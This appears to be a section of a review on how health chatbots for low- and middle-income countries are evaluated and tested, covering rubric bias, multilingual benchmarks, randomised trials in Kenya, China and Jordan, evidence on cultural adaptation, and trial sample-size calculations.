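Suppose a mother asks a chatbot what to do about her two-year-old's diarrhoea. It tells her to give oral rehydration solution after every loose stool, and to go to the health post if the child's eyes look sunken or he stops passing urine. A hypothetical rubric might score this reply as follows.

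| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends oral rehydration solution | +9 | Yes | 9 |
| Gives signs of dehydration that need urgent care | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Suggests phoning the paediatrician's out-of-hours line | +4 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a drug to stop the diarrhoea | -8 | No | 0 |

The positive points add up to 20, so the reply scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. If it had also recommended a drug to stop the diarrhoea, which can be dangerous for a toddler, it would have scored 8 out of 20, or 40%. The reply loses a fifth of the marks for not including advice to phone a paediatrician, although that advice would not help a mother in a village without one.

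### Where Myna Bolo lost points

Dey and colleagues tested Myna Bolo, the Mumbai chatbot, on HealthBench's questions about sexual and reproductive health. They found 637 such questions and used the 330 that consist of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined the other 86, mostly because they mentioned places its library doesn't cover, such as Egypt or Germany, or needed specialist knowledge, such as hospital billing codes. The researchers scored only the 244 answers and describe the scores as consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

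They attribute much of this to Western bias in the rubrics and give seven examples. The last column of the table below gives a separate judgement of each.

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the criterion required | Why it lost the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law against it in India; a shawl gives privacy | Legal protection in the United States | Western bias |
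| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals; 150–300 rupees in a shop | US insurance cover and prices of up to $3,500 | Western bias |
| What does IVF cost? | 100,000–250,000 rupees per cycle | Prices in America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa | Rubric too broad for a local service |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret, sardines and others | High-mercury fish to avoid | Real omission, though the list is American |
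| Depressed two weeks after giving birth | Warm milk, herbal tea, meditation; a doctor if it persists | Examples of antidepressants | Real omission |
| Period two weeks late | Several causes; a test "if there's a chance" | A test if sexually active | Tactful wording, less clear advice |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice on 48 hours of bleeding | Advice for a woman aged 48 | Ambiguous question |

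The researchers are clearly right about breastfeeding and the coil. A woman in Mumbai has no use for information about American law or insurance, and including it might confuse her. The IVF criterion is a weaker example of Western bias because it also covers Asia and Africa. It suits an assistant with users anywhere in the world, but Myna Bolo's designers can assume its users live in India.

The fish example is weaker. The full criterion, in the appendix to Dey and colleagues' article, is a list of fish to avoid: king mackerel, marlin, orange roughy, shark, swordfish, tilefish and bigeye tuna. The body of the article summarises it as a list of fish that are safe to eat, which would vary by market. Myna Bolo named safe fish and warned against eating raw fish, but did not name any species high in mercury. Some of the American list is irrelevant in Mumbai, but shark is sold there, and so is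 *surmai*, a close relative of king mackerel. A good Indian rubric would still warn against high-mercury fish but name local species.

Postnatal depression is the most serious case. The woman wrote that she was crying every day, could not sleep, and did not know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor. She asked for medicines, "maybe herbal". Myna Bolo told her it was normal to feel this way and suggested professional help if the feelings didn't go away. Low mood is common in the first days after a birth but usually lifts within about two weeks, and she had already reached that point. The reply didn't mention thoughts of harming herself or the baby, which would make her case urgent. It also didn't offer to pass her question to a human expert, which Myna Bolo can do.

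The reply deserved to lose points because it left out that effective treatment exists, including talking therapy and medicines that a doctor can prescribe to breastfeeding women. Dey and colleagues defend the reply on the grounds that the drugs in the criterion are unavailable in India without a prescription and that the chatbot should not recommend medication. This is a good reason not to tell her to take sertraline, but the chatbot could still have told her that these treatments exist. The criterion is badly worded for India because it also names brexanolone and zuranolone, newer drugs that a Mumbai clinic is unlikely to stock.

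The question about heavy bleeding isn't cultural. Myna Bolo serves mainly younger women, so reading "48" as hours rather than age was reasonable, but a reply that covered both meanings would have been better.

Three of the seven examples therefore support the researchers' explanation fairly well, two reveal real gaps in the advice, and two depend on wording. These proportions may not hold for all 244 answers, because Dey and colleagues picked the examples as illustrations. They report no average score and no other chatbot's score on the same questions. The two reviewers who looked for bias were co-authors, as were members of the foundation that built the chatbot.

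### How much a foreign rubric distorts scores

Dey and colleagues recommend keeping HealthBench and adding checks that vary by region. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of change in Japan. They prepared two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench consultations, one a plain machine translation and the other adapted to Japanese clinics, medicines and guidelines. A language model drafted the adaptations, a specialist chose or corrected them, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The specialists wrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, so adapting a rubric may be affordable for poorer countries too.

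Claude Opus 5.5 told a user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated rubric gave points only for Brazilian emergency numbers. The reply scored 51% under that rubric and 84% under the adapted one. Across 18 models with three attempts each, none of the 54 replies earned the points for emergency numbers under the translated rubric, while 48 did under the adapted one.

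The average score rose much less, from 42.4% to 45.1%, and the ranking of the models barely changed. When the same grader marked identical replies with both rubrics, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Some of these changes are noise, since its verdict also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were the same in both versions. Using a foreign rubric can therefore lead to many wrong verdicts on individual criteria without changing the overall result much.

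Japan is a rich country with a well-staffed health system, so the distortion in India could be larger. Foreign criteria could also have lowered Myna Bolo's scores more than those of a general-purpose model, which tends to hedge by mentioning several countries. Even so, the average shift was under three percentage points, so foreign criteria alone are unlikely to explain the consistently low scores.

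More than a third of the faults the Japanese doctors corrected were mistakes in HealthBench itself, unrelated to country. For example, one criterion took away eight points for good first-aid advice, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine.

### Norms that users only hint at

A rubric adapted to a country still applies the same standards to everyone there. In CCBENCH, Varadarajan and colleagues tried to test whether a model adjusts to the individual. They created 60 fictional users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They took cultural norms, such as fasting during Ramadan or letting a senior relative make medical decisions, from published health profiles of these cultures.

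Each norm is linked to one or more values, and the researchers randomly decided which values each user held. A user who held most of the values behind a norm followed it, one who rejected most of them avoided it, and one who was evenly split was neutral. Two Nepali users can therefore want opposite things, which keeps the test from rewarding stereotypes.

A language model then wrote 18 earlier conversations for each user. In these, the user never names a country or culture, but might mention eating halal food or say "yes" just to show they are listening. Each user asked 52 questions taken from real health forums. GPT-5.2 scored every answer against a checklist of how the answer should accommodate that user's norms.

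| Model | What it received | Followed norms the user keeps | Avoided norms the user rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Question and a list of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Question only | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Question and earlier conversations | 4.9% | 45.3% |
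| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Question and a list of the user's norms | 26.7% | 39.4% |

The models seem much better at avoiding unwanted norms than at following wanted ones. But GPT-5.2 avoided nearly as many unwanted norms when it knew nothing about the user, which suggests that it was mostly giving standard advice that happened to suit people who had rejected tradition. Telling the model the user's norms helped far more than leaving it to infer them, which supports asking users directly about matters such as fasting.

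The very low figures for following norms probably exaggerate the problem. The checklist covers every norm the user keeps or rejects, and a fictional Chinese user followed nearly eight on average. The Chinese norms include avoiding appointments on dates with a four in them and being reluctant to donate organs, and a sensible answer about a skin complaint would mention neither. The scoring is also unreliable. When two people checked 50 answers, GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two people agreed with each other only 74% of the time. The comparisons between rows are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

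### Indian models and Indian values

*Fluent but Foreign* found that language models built in India reflected Indian culture no better than global models did. Agarwal and colleagues placed each model on a map of countries' values drawn from the World Values Survey. With ordinary prompts, the average American was closer to India on this map than any of the Indian models was.

One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern. About 30% of Indians answered "very good" and 17% "very bad". Sarvam-M, the Indian model that performed best overall, put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which was also the answer 63% of Americans chose.

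This mismatch with public opinion is hard to see as a fault in a health chatbot. Few people would want a chatbot to share the preference for sons that Myna's users sometimes face, but it needs to know that the preference exists and what it may mean for the woman asking. Tests of values are therefore less relevant to health than tests of knowledge and etiquette, on which the Indian models also disappointed. Sarvam-M's developers made it by further training a French model, Mistral. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether it's acceptable to pass the salt with the left hand, Mistral was right 61% of the time and Sarvam-M 35%.

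The researchers also asked 115 Indians to write short essays, most of them with suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M suggested celebrating India's Independence Day with a barbecue. When it was told that the writer was Indian, its suggestions always began with Indian food, festivals and celebrities, but described them like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". A health chatbot might similarly add turmeric to an American diet sheet without otherwise adapting it for Indian patients.

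These results apply to fairly small models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A larger Indian model trained on more Indian writing might do better.

### Newer models in African and South Asian languages

Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, the best models in the Rwandan study, are now several generations old. The most thorough test of their successors is *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu, and two medical experts checked every translation.

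The strongest models now do almost as well in lower-resource languages as in others. Five proprietary models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. They were right 79% to 84% of the time in the three lower-resource languages, where none of the other nine models exceeded 60%. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others. GPT-4o refused to answer 2% of the open-ended questions in Zulu, and GPT-5.4 refused none.

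The other nine include the models that a local team could download and modify. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu. Models with specialised medical training showed this drop too. Some of the difference is probably due to age, since most of the downloadable models date from 2024 or 2025. Still, a project that chooses a downloadable model to save money or protect patients' data should test it in the local language first.

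HealMed tests how well models handle different languages rather than whether their answers fit local conditions, because its questions come from existing English collections. It also uses a language model to score open-ended answers. The researchers compared the model's scores with those of medical experts in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and found a close match only in Thai. They did not make this comparison in Swahili or Zulu.

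Scores can depend more on who does the scoring than on the language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 30 HealthBench questions in six languages. Gemini scored 68% in Swahili, 54% in Yoruba and 44% in English. A language model scored the English answers, and pairs of bilingual medical experts scored the rest. Gemini is very unlikely to be worse in English, so the experts were probably more generous. With only 30 questions, some of the variation is also due to chance.

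There is less evidence for South Asian languages, and HealMed includes none of them. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues, 2026), gynaecologists assessed answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about pregnancy. The quality of the answers depended on both the model and the language of the question. Outside health, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which are now out of date, performed fairly well in African languages on average but better in English. Wolof and Yoruba were among the languages in which they performed worst.

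### Why Rwanda and India gave different results

The Rwandan and Indian studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Rwanda | India |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Trained health workers describing cases | HealthBench |
| Typical question | Complete, with the patient's details | Often short, with no country given |
| What was tested | Models not built for Rwanda | A chatbot built for Mumbai |
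| Standard of comparison | Local doctors' and nurses' answers | A list of criteria |
| Who scored | Senior Rwandan doctors | A language model |

The Rwandan workers had already done much of the cultural interpretation before the model received anything. They had listened to the family, decided which details mattered and often suggested a diagnosis. A patient's own message is harder to interpret. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt in Kigali to build software that sorts Kinyarwanda messages by urgency. Bayizere calls the Rwandan collection the most useful clinical resource in the language but notes that it records what health workers ask clinicians, while the software needed examples of what patients tell health workers. Bayizere's first attempt, using translated phrases, produced grammatical sentences that no patient would say, which lacked the borrowed words for malaria, blood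 pressure and sugar that people use in conversation.

Each Rwandan case was also a single question with a single answer, so the test could not detect whether a model would misread a later message in a conversation, such as a worried mother's fourth. The results are therefore good evidence about tools that advise health workers, such as ASHABot in India, but weak evidence about tools that talk to patients.

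The preference for long answers may explain more of the disagreement than culture does. Rwandan doctors marked down their GP colleagues' short answers for leaving things out. HealthBench's criteria often call for symptoms, treatments, helplines and insurance in the same reply, but Myna Bolo, the Mumbai chatbot, gives short answers because its users, many of whom have limited literacy, prefer a few clear steps. On this reading, the GPs and the chatbot both lost points for brevity. A trained health worker may find a longer answer useful, but a woman reading on a small phone may stop before she reaches the warning signs. Short answers should still include those signs, which the reply about postnatal depression left out.

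Neither study collected the views of the people who would receive the advice. Patients can't be expected to notice when advice leaves out a danger sign, as experts do, but a patient knows whether she understood the message, can afford the treatment and could repeat the advice to her husband. The Rwandan doctors' scores for local context are informed guesses about these things.

Researchers could test these explanations by starting with patients' own messages and letting both models and clinicians ask follow-up questions. They could cut all the answers to the same length and hide who wrote them. Local doctors would score safety, and patients would say what they understood and what they would do next. If the models' lead over the clinicians disappeared, length would mostly explain the Rwandan result.

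## Trials: whether health chatbots work and whether adaptation helps

A randomised trial is needed to find out whether a woman who reads a chatbot's answer will act on it, because a good score from a panel of doctors doesn't show this. Trials in LMICs have mostly compared a chatbot with no chatbot. This comparison can't establish whether a version adapted to its users' culture does better than an unadapted one, because an adapted chatbot may succeed through its reminders and medical facts, which the unadapted version would also have had.

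### PROMPTS, a text service for pregnant women in Kenya

PROMPTS is a free service from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health. According to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*, it began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after a birth. There were too few staff for the home visits, so Jacaranda turned the checklist into text messages and refined them in focus groups with mothers.

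PROMPTS sends women appointment reminders and messages timed to the stage of their pregnancy. Women can write back with questions, which software sorts by topic and urgency. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that clinics in 24 counties use PROMPTS and that it receives about 15,000 questions a day. The software flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and sends them directly to a nurse, who can look at the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Eighteen nurses answer questions and check the quality of the automated replies.

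PROMPTS understands English, Swahili and Sheng, a mixture of the two that is popular in Nairobi. Jacaranda has built versions in Twi and Hausa as it expands into parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania. Its director of technology told NPR that anyone who gave the Nigerian answer to a nutrition question in Kenya would get "laughed out of the room".

### The PROMPTS trial

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021. Half the facilities invited women to join PROMPTS. The team randomised facilities instead of individual women because women normally sign up at a clinic. Interviewers phoned the women near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. In the facilities that offered PROMPTS, 85% of women said they had received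 pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% in the others.

The researchers grouped the outcomes into six areas and scored each woman in each area. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. A difference of 0.08 SD would move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

| Area | Difference in SD | Example | Without PROMPTS | With PROMPTS |
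|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | Signs of labour a woman could name | 1.81 | 2.04 |
| Preparing for the birth | 0.08 | Preparations made | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Routine care | 0.07 | Had the recommended postnatal visits | 41% | 48% |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04, not significant | Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | Always put the baby to sleep on its back | 3% | 5% |
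| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 | Provider discussed family planning | 53% | 61% |

These are small gains, but Jacaranda estimates that PROMPTS costs only 74 cents per woman for her whole time on the service. The estimates of the gains include women who were invited but never joined, so the effect on those who joined was probably about a third larger.

The evidence is strongest for knowledge and newborn care. The differences in the table are adjusted for characteristics such as the women's education and county. Without adjustment, they are about the same size, but only those two areas remain statistically significant after correction for testing six areas at once. Adjustment is reasonable with only 40 facilities, because chance can easily leave the groups unequal. For example, 40% of women in the PROMPTS group often sent texts, compared with 34% in the other group.

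All the outcomes were reported by women to an interviewer, and the women knew whether they had been getting messages. A mother who had been advised by message to put her baby to sleep on its back would know which answer the interviewer hoped to hear, which makes it more striking that only 5% said they always did so. The advice may have clashed with families' customs about how a baby should sleep, or mothers may have forgotten it. The researchers did not ask why, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

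One of the service's main aims was to help women respond to danger signs, but its effect there was small and uncertain. A woman who learns from a text that bleeding is dangerous may still need money, transport and her family's agreement to reach a hospital. It is also unclear which part of PROMPTS produced the gains, because the trial tested the messages, reminders and helpdesk together. Jacaranda's own records suggest that a quarter of enrolled women never answer a message or ask a question, so they only receive texts.

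### Chatbots in China and Jordan

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM chatbot with parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui province. HPV is the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. The chatbot used GPT-4 with a library of information from Chinese health authorities, and parents could choose to talk to an "expert" or a warmer "nurse". The researchers randomised 180 school classes and analysed results from 2,671 parents.

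After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who received only the usual local promotion. Most of these were bookings. Seventeen girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had been vaccinated. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the other group.

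Parents in the chatbot group also learned more about HPV, but their willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine changed no more than other parents'. Many consulted a professional but didn't go on to have their child vaccinated, perhaps because of practical obstacles that a better chatbot can't remove. Families there pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them prefer costs $183 and often has a waiting list of six months or more.

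Part of the effect may also come from reminders, because the trial's coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days and sent the other group nothing equivalent. Parents who used the nurse were about twice as likely to book or vaccinate as those who used only the expert. The nurse's friendlier manner may have helped, but parents picked the character themselves, and those who tried both may already have been more interested.

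Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) measured symptoms as well as behaviour in a trial in Jordan, *A guided chatbot based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents*. They randomly assigned 344 young adults to enhanced usual care or to STARS, a WHO programme of ten chatbot sessions and five short weekly support calls. *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* reports that the chatbot, Salam, is scripted and that its developers adapted it for Jordan after consulting young people in several LMICs. Three months after treatment, anxiety and depression had fallen significantly more in the STARS group, according to eMHIC's *Guided Chatbot Intervention Reduces Anxiety and Depression Among Young People in Jordan*.

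This trial is the best evidence here that a programme built around a chatbot can improve health in an LMIC. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the weekly calls, since distressed young people may benefit from anyone phoning to ask how they are. It also can't show whether the Jordanian adaptation mattered, because nobody received an unadapted version of Salam.

Two other Chinese trials tested LLM chatbots that researchers had co-designed with patients and health workers. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave some of 2,069 hospital patients a chatbot that took their history before they saw a specialist. Specialists who received the chatbot's report finished consultations in 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 minutes without it, and patients found communication easier. The trial did not measure whether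 patients' health improved.

In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, all 2,113 participants used the chatbot, and the researchers randomly assigned some to also get short videos on how to use it. The videos helped people recognise their health needs, but the trial did not test co-design or the chatbot itself. The researchers had wanted a group with ordinary care but dropped it because primary care doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

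### Why so few trials measure health

Serious illness is rare enough over a few months that a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a change. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a Kenyan trial in which an LLM assisted clinicians rather than patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 people. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the LLM and 2.0% without, which was not a significant difference. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, more than the whole trial enrolled. Accounting for patients who share a clinician would raise that number.

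*Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of LLM chatbots for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Half were technical evaluations. Results on behaviour or physical health were sparse and came mostly from pilots or short studies.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such trials, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with something minimal, such as a leaflet. People may then improve because they are getting attention or expect to feel better, and the improvement may be wrongly attributed to the chatbot's advice.

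### The meta-analysis that doubts adaptation

*Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022), whose full title suggests that the work may not pay off, reviews randomised trials of websites, apps and text-message programmes that developers had adapted for a new cultural group. The 13 trials it found tested programmes on diet, exercise, smoking, alcohol and safer sex. Of the 10,747 participants, 8,000 were in a single Chinese trial of anti-smoking texts.

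The review's main figures are differences, again in standard deviations, between adapted programmes and another form of help, such as standard care or general health information.

| Comparison | Trials | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All health behaviours, up to five months | 4 | 0.10 | -0.19 to 0.40 |
| All health behaviours, six months or more | 6 | 0.20 | -0.11 to 0.51 |
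| Physical activity, six months or more | 3 | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.71 |

Only the result for physical activity is statistically significant. The abstract reports two overall averages, although according to the article the trials differed too much to pool. The intervals around these averages are wide enough to include both a slight harm and a benefit larger than most digital programmes achieve, so "no significant difference" means that the trials were inconclusive.

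A more basic problem is that none of the 13 trials compared an adapted programme with the unadapted original. In one of the exercise trials, inactive Latina women in the United States used either an adapted exercise website or a Spanish-language website about other health topics. This comparison tests whether the exercise programme worked, but measuring what the adaptation added would have required a third group that used a plain translation of the programme.

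Balci and colleagues say clearly among their limitations that nobody had compared adapted programmes with non-adapted ones. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* nevertheless reports them as concluding that adapted programmes were no better than non-adapted ones.

The trials are also poor evidence about LMICs and about deep adaptation. Seven took place in the United States and none in a low-income country. Nine of the 13 programmes had only surface changes. The other four had deep changes, and two of them were among the three exercise programmes behind the one clear benefit. One of those two, for Filipino Americans with diabetes, brought relatives into the clinic visits. Deep adaptation might have helped, or step counts might rise in almost any programme that asks people to walk more, and two trials are too few to tell which.

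### The evidence in favour

The evidence for adaptation comes mainly from psychological treatment. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) report in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* that, in research on refugees and migrants, adapted treatments had slightly larger effects and fewer dropouts than unadapted ones. Balci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which face-to-face health programmes did better if they involved family members or religious values, both of which are deep changes in Resnicow's sense.

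It makes sense that adaptation would help therapy more than a vaccine reminder. A therapist has to explain the patient's distress in a way the patient believes, and ideas about what causes distress differ between cultures, while a reminder works if it arrives on the right day. The lower dropout may matter most for chatbots, because their users can leave quickly. Klapow and colleagues found that the median ParentText user stayed for two days.

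When reviewers compare adapted treatments in some trials with unadapted ones in others, the patients and therapists differ too, so adaptation may not explain all of the difference in results. The advantage of adaptation has also not clearly carried over to software. *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders* lists 17 components that developers can adapt, from language and characters to the goals of treatment, and found that programmes had changed 11.6 of them on average. None of the 55 studies in that review compared an adapted programme with the original, and in most cases there was no clear evidence that adaptation made the programme more effective or kept people using it.

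### Adaptation by AI

Adaptation would take less effort if AI could do it. Demetry and colleagues took two exercises from Swedish online therapy, one on facing feared situations and one on noticing automatic thoughts. An AI system and a psychologist each translated both into Arabic and adapted them, following the same eight-part guidance. The psychologist, who had a Syrian background and lived in Sweden, had adapted online therapy before and took 4.5 hours.

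The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants, refugees and their adult children, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each read two of the four texts without knowing who had written them. They scored each text for cultural relevance, on a scale from 5 to 25, and for how acceptable they found it.

On the first text they read, raters scored the AI's versions about 18.5 for cultural relevance and the psychologist's about 16.4, a significant difference. On the second text, the scores were 18.2 and 17.9, not a real difference. The AI and the psychologist scored about equally on acceptability both times. The AI therefore at least matched one psychologist, but in a language with plenty of written text to learn from, and Kinyarwanda or Quechua would be a harder test.

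The raters were not patients, and about three-quarters had a university degree. They rated the texts without doing the exercises. The experiment also had no plain translation for comparison, so it can't show that either the AI or the psychologist improved on one. A text can seem culturally relevant because it mentions familiar foods and proverbs, as the Indian model's essay suggestions did, and still give advice that a family would reject.

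Tao and colleagues tested a different shortcut, training the model on local conversations. Before their hospital trial, they recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres across 11 Chinese provinces and fine-tuned a copy of their co-designed chatbot on them. They ran both versions on 300 simulated patients, and experts scored the reports out of 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

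| | Co-designed chatbot | Same chatbot, also trained on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Ordering tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The extra training made the chatbot more like a hurried local doctor. It skipped questions, gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases that needed one and picked up an unfriendly tone. The experts came from the panel that had helped refine the co-designed version, which may have favoured that version, but the gaps are large. Local data records what happens in local clinics, including what patients dislike about them. A team may want a chatbot to speak as people in Gansu do without copying how overworked clinics there practise medicine.

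### Why direct comparisons are rare

Money is one reason not to test an adapted chatbot against the original. A team that has spent its budget on adaptation would have to pay to keep a second version running, and funders usually want to know whether the service works, not whether adapting it helped. Partners may also object to giving some people a version that everyone involved believes is worse. In many places the original isn't usable because it is in English. Nkabane-Nkholongo and colleagues, who adapted Gabby for Lesotho, could have offered the American character to half the women, but its advice was written for another health system.

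A better comparison would avoid the last problem by giving both groups a chatbot in their own language with correct local facts, such as national guidelines, available medicines and clinic hours. Withholding those would be unsafe. Only the adapted version would also use what its makers learned about the users, for example how they refer to sex and pregnancy, who makes decisions at home, which home remedies they use and how to address an older woman. Any difference in results would then be due to the cultural adaptation, not to one group getting wrong local information.

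LLMs make it much easier to test an adapted chatbot against an unadapted one. The adaptation may be largely a page of standing instructions, a dictionary and a set of examples, so a developer can produce the unadapted version by leaving them out. The software can assign each new user to a version at random. Because everyone gets a chatbot, a trial can also keep users from knowing which version they have, which the PROMPTS trial could not do.

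The remaining difficulty is that the effect of adaptation may be small. The whole PROMPTS service changed outcomes by less than a tenth of a standard deviation compared with not receiving it. Adaptation is only one part of a service, so adapting a similar chatbot would probably change outcomes by less.

### How many people the trial would need

Suppose that a pregnancy service like PROMPTS ran this trial and chose symptoms of depression three months after the birth as its main outcome. Depression is common enough to measure, interviewers can assess it by phone, and it is a matter of health, not just knowledge. The number of women needed in each group is

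n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting one that is. If d is 0.1, each group needs 15.68 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568 women. The PROMPTS interviewers reached about 90% of women after the birth, so the trial should enrol 1,568 ÷ 0.9, or 1,743 per group, which makes 3,486 in all.

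That assumes the software assigns women one by one. If the trial assigned whole clinics, as the PROMPTS trial did, it would need more women, because women at the same clinic tend to resemble one another and each adds less information. Vatsa and colleagues planned for about 120 women per clinic and assumed that 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinics. With 108 of the 120 interviewed, the trial would need 1 + (107 × 0.01) = 2.07 times as many women, or 31 clinics per group.

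| Expected difference (SD) | Women interviewed per group | Total to enrol, assigned one by one | Total to enrol, assigned by clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 872 | 1,920 in 16 clinics |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | 3,486 | 7,440 in 62 clinics |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 13,938 | 29,040 in 242 clinics |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. A study the size of the Jordanian one, with 344 people, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. If a study that size compared adapted and unadapted versions of a chatbot and found no significant difference, adaptation might still have a smaller benefit.

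Assigning women one by one is clearly the better choice. Sisters might compare messages or share a phone, but a little mixing would be a smaller problem than doubling the trial's size. Finding 3,486 participants should be easy, since that is half a percent of the roughly 700,000 people who NPR says use PROMPTS each year. Most of the expense would be in the interviews. The interviewers should not know which version a woman had. The analysis should include women who stopped replying after a day, because if adaptation works mainly by keeping people from leaving, comparing only those who stayed would miss the effect.

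The researchers would also need to decide beforehand what size of benefit would justify the work. On a depression questionnaire where scores typically have a standard deviation of five points, 0.1 SD is half a point, which no individual woman would notice. Whether that benefit is worth paying for depends on how many women use the chatbot. If adapting it cost $100,000, the cost per user would be about 14 cents with 700,000 users and $291 with 344.
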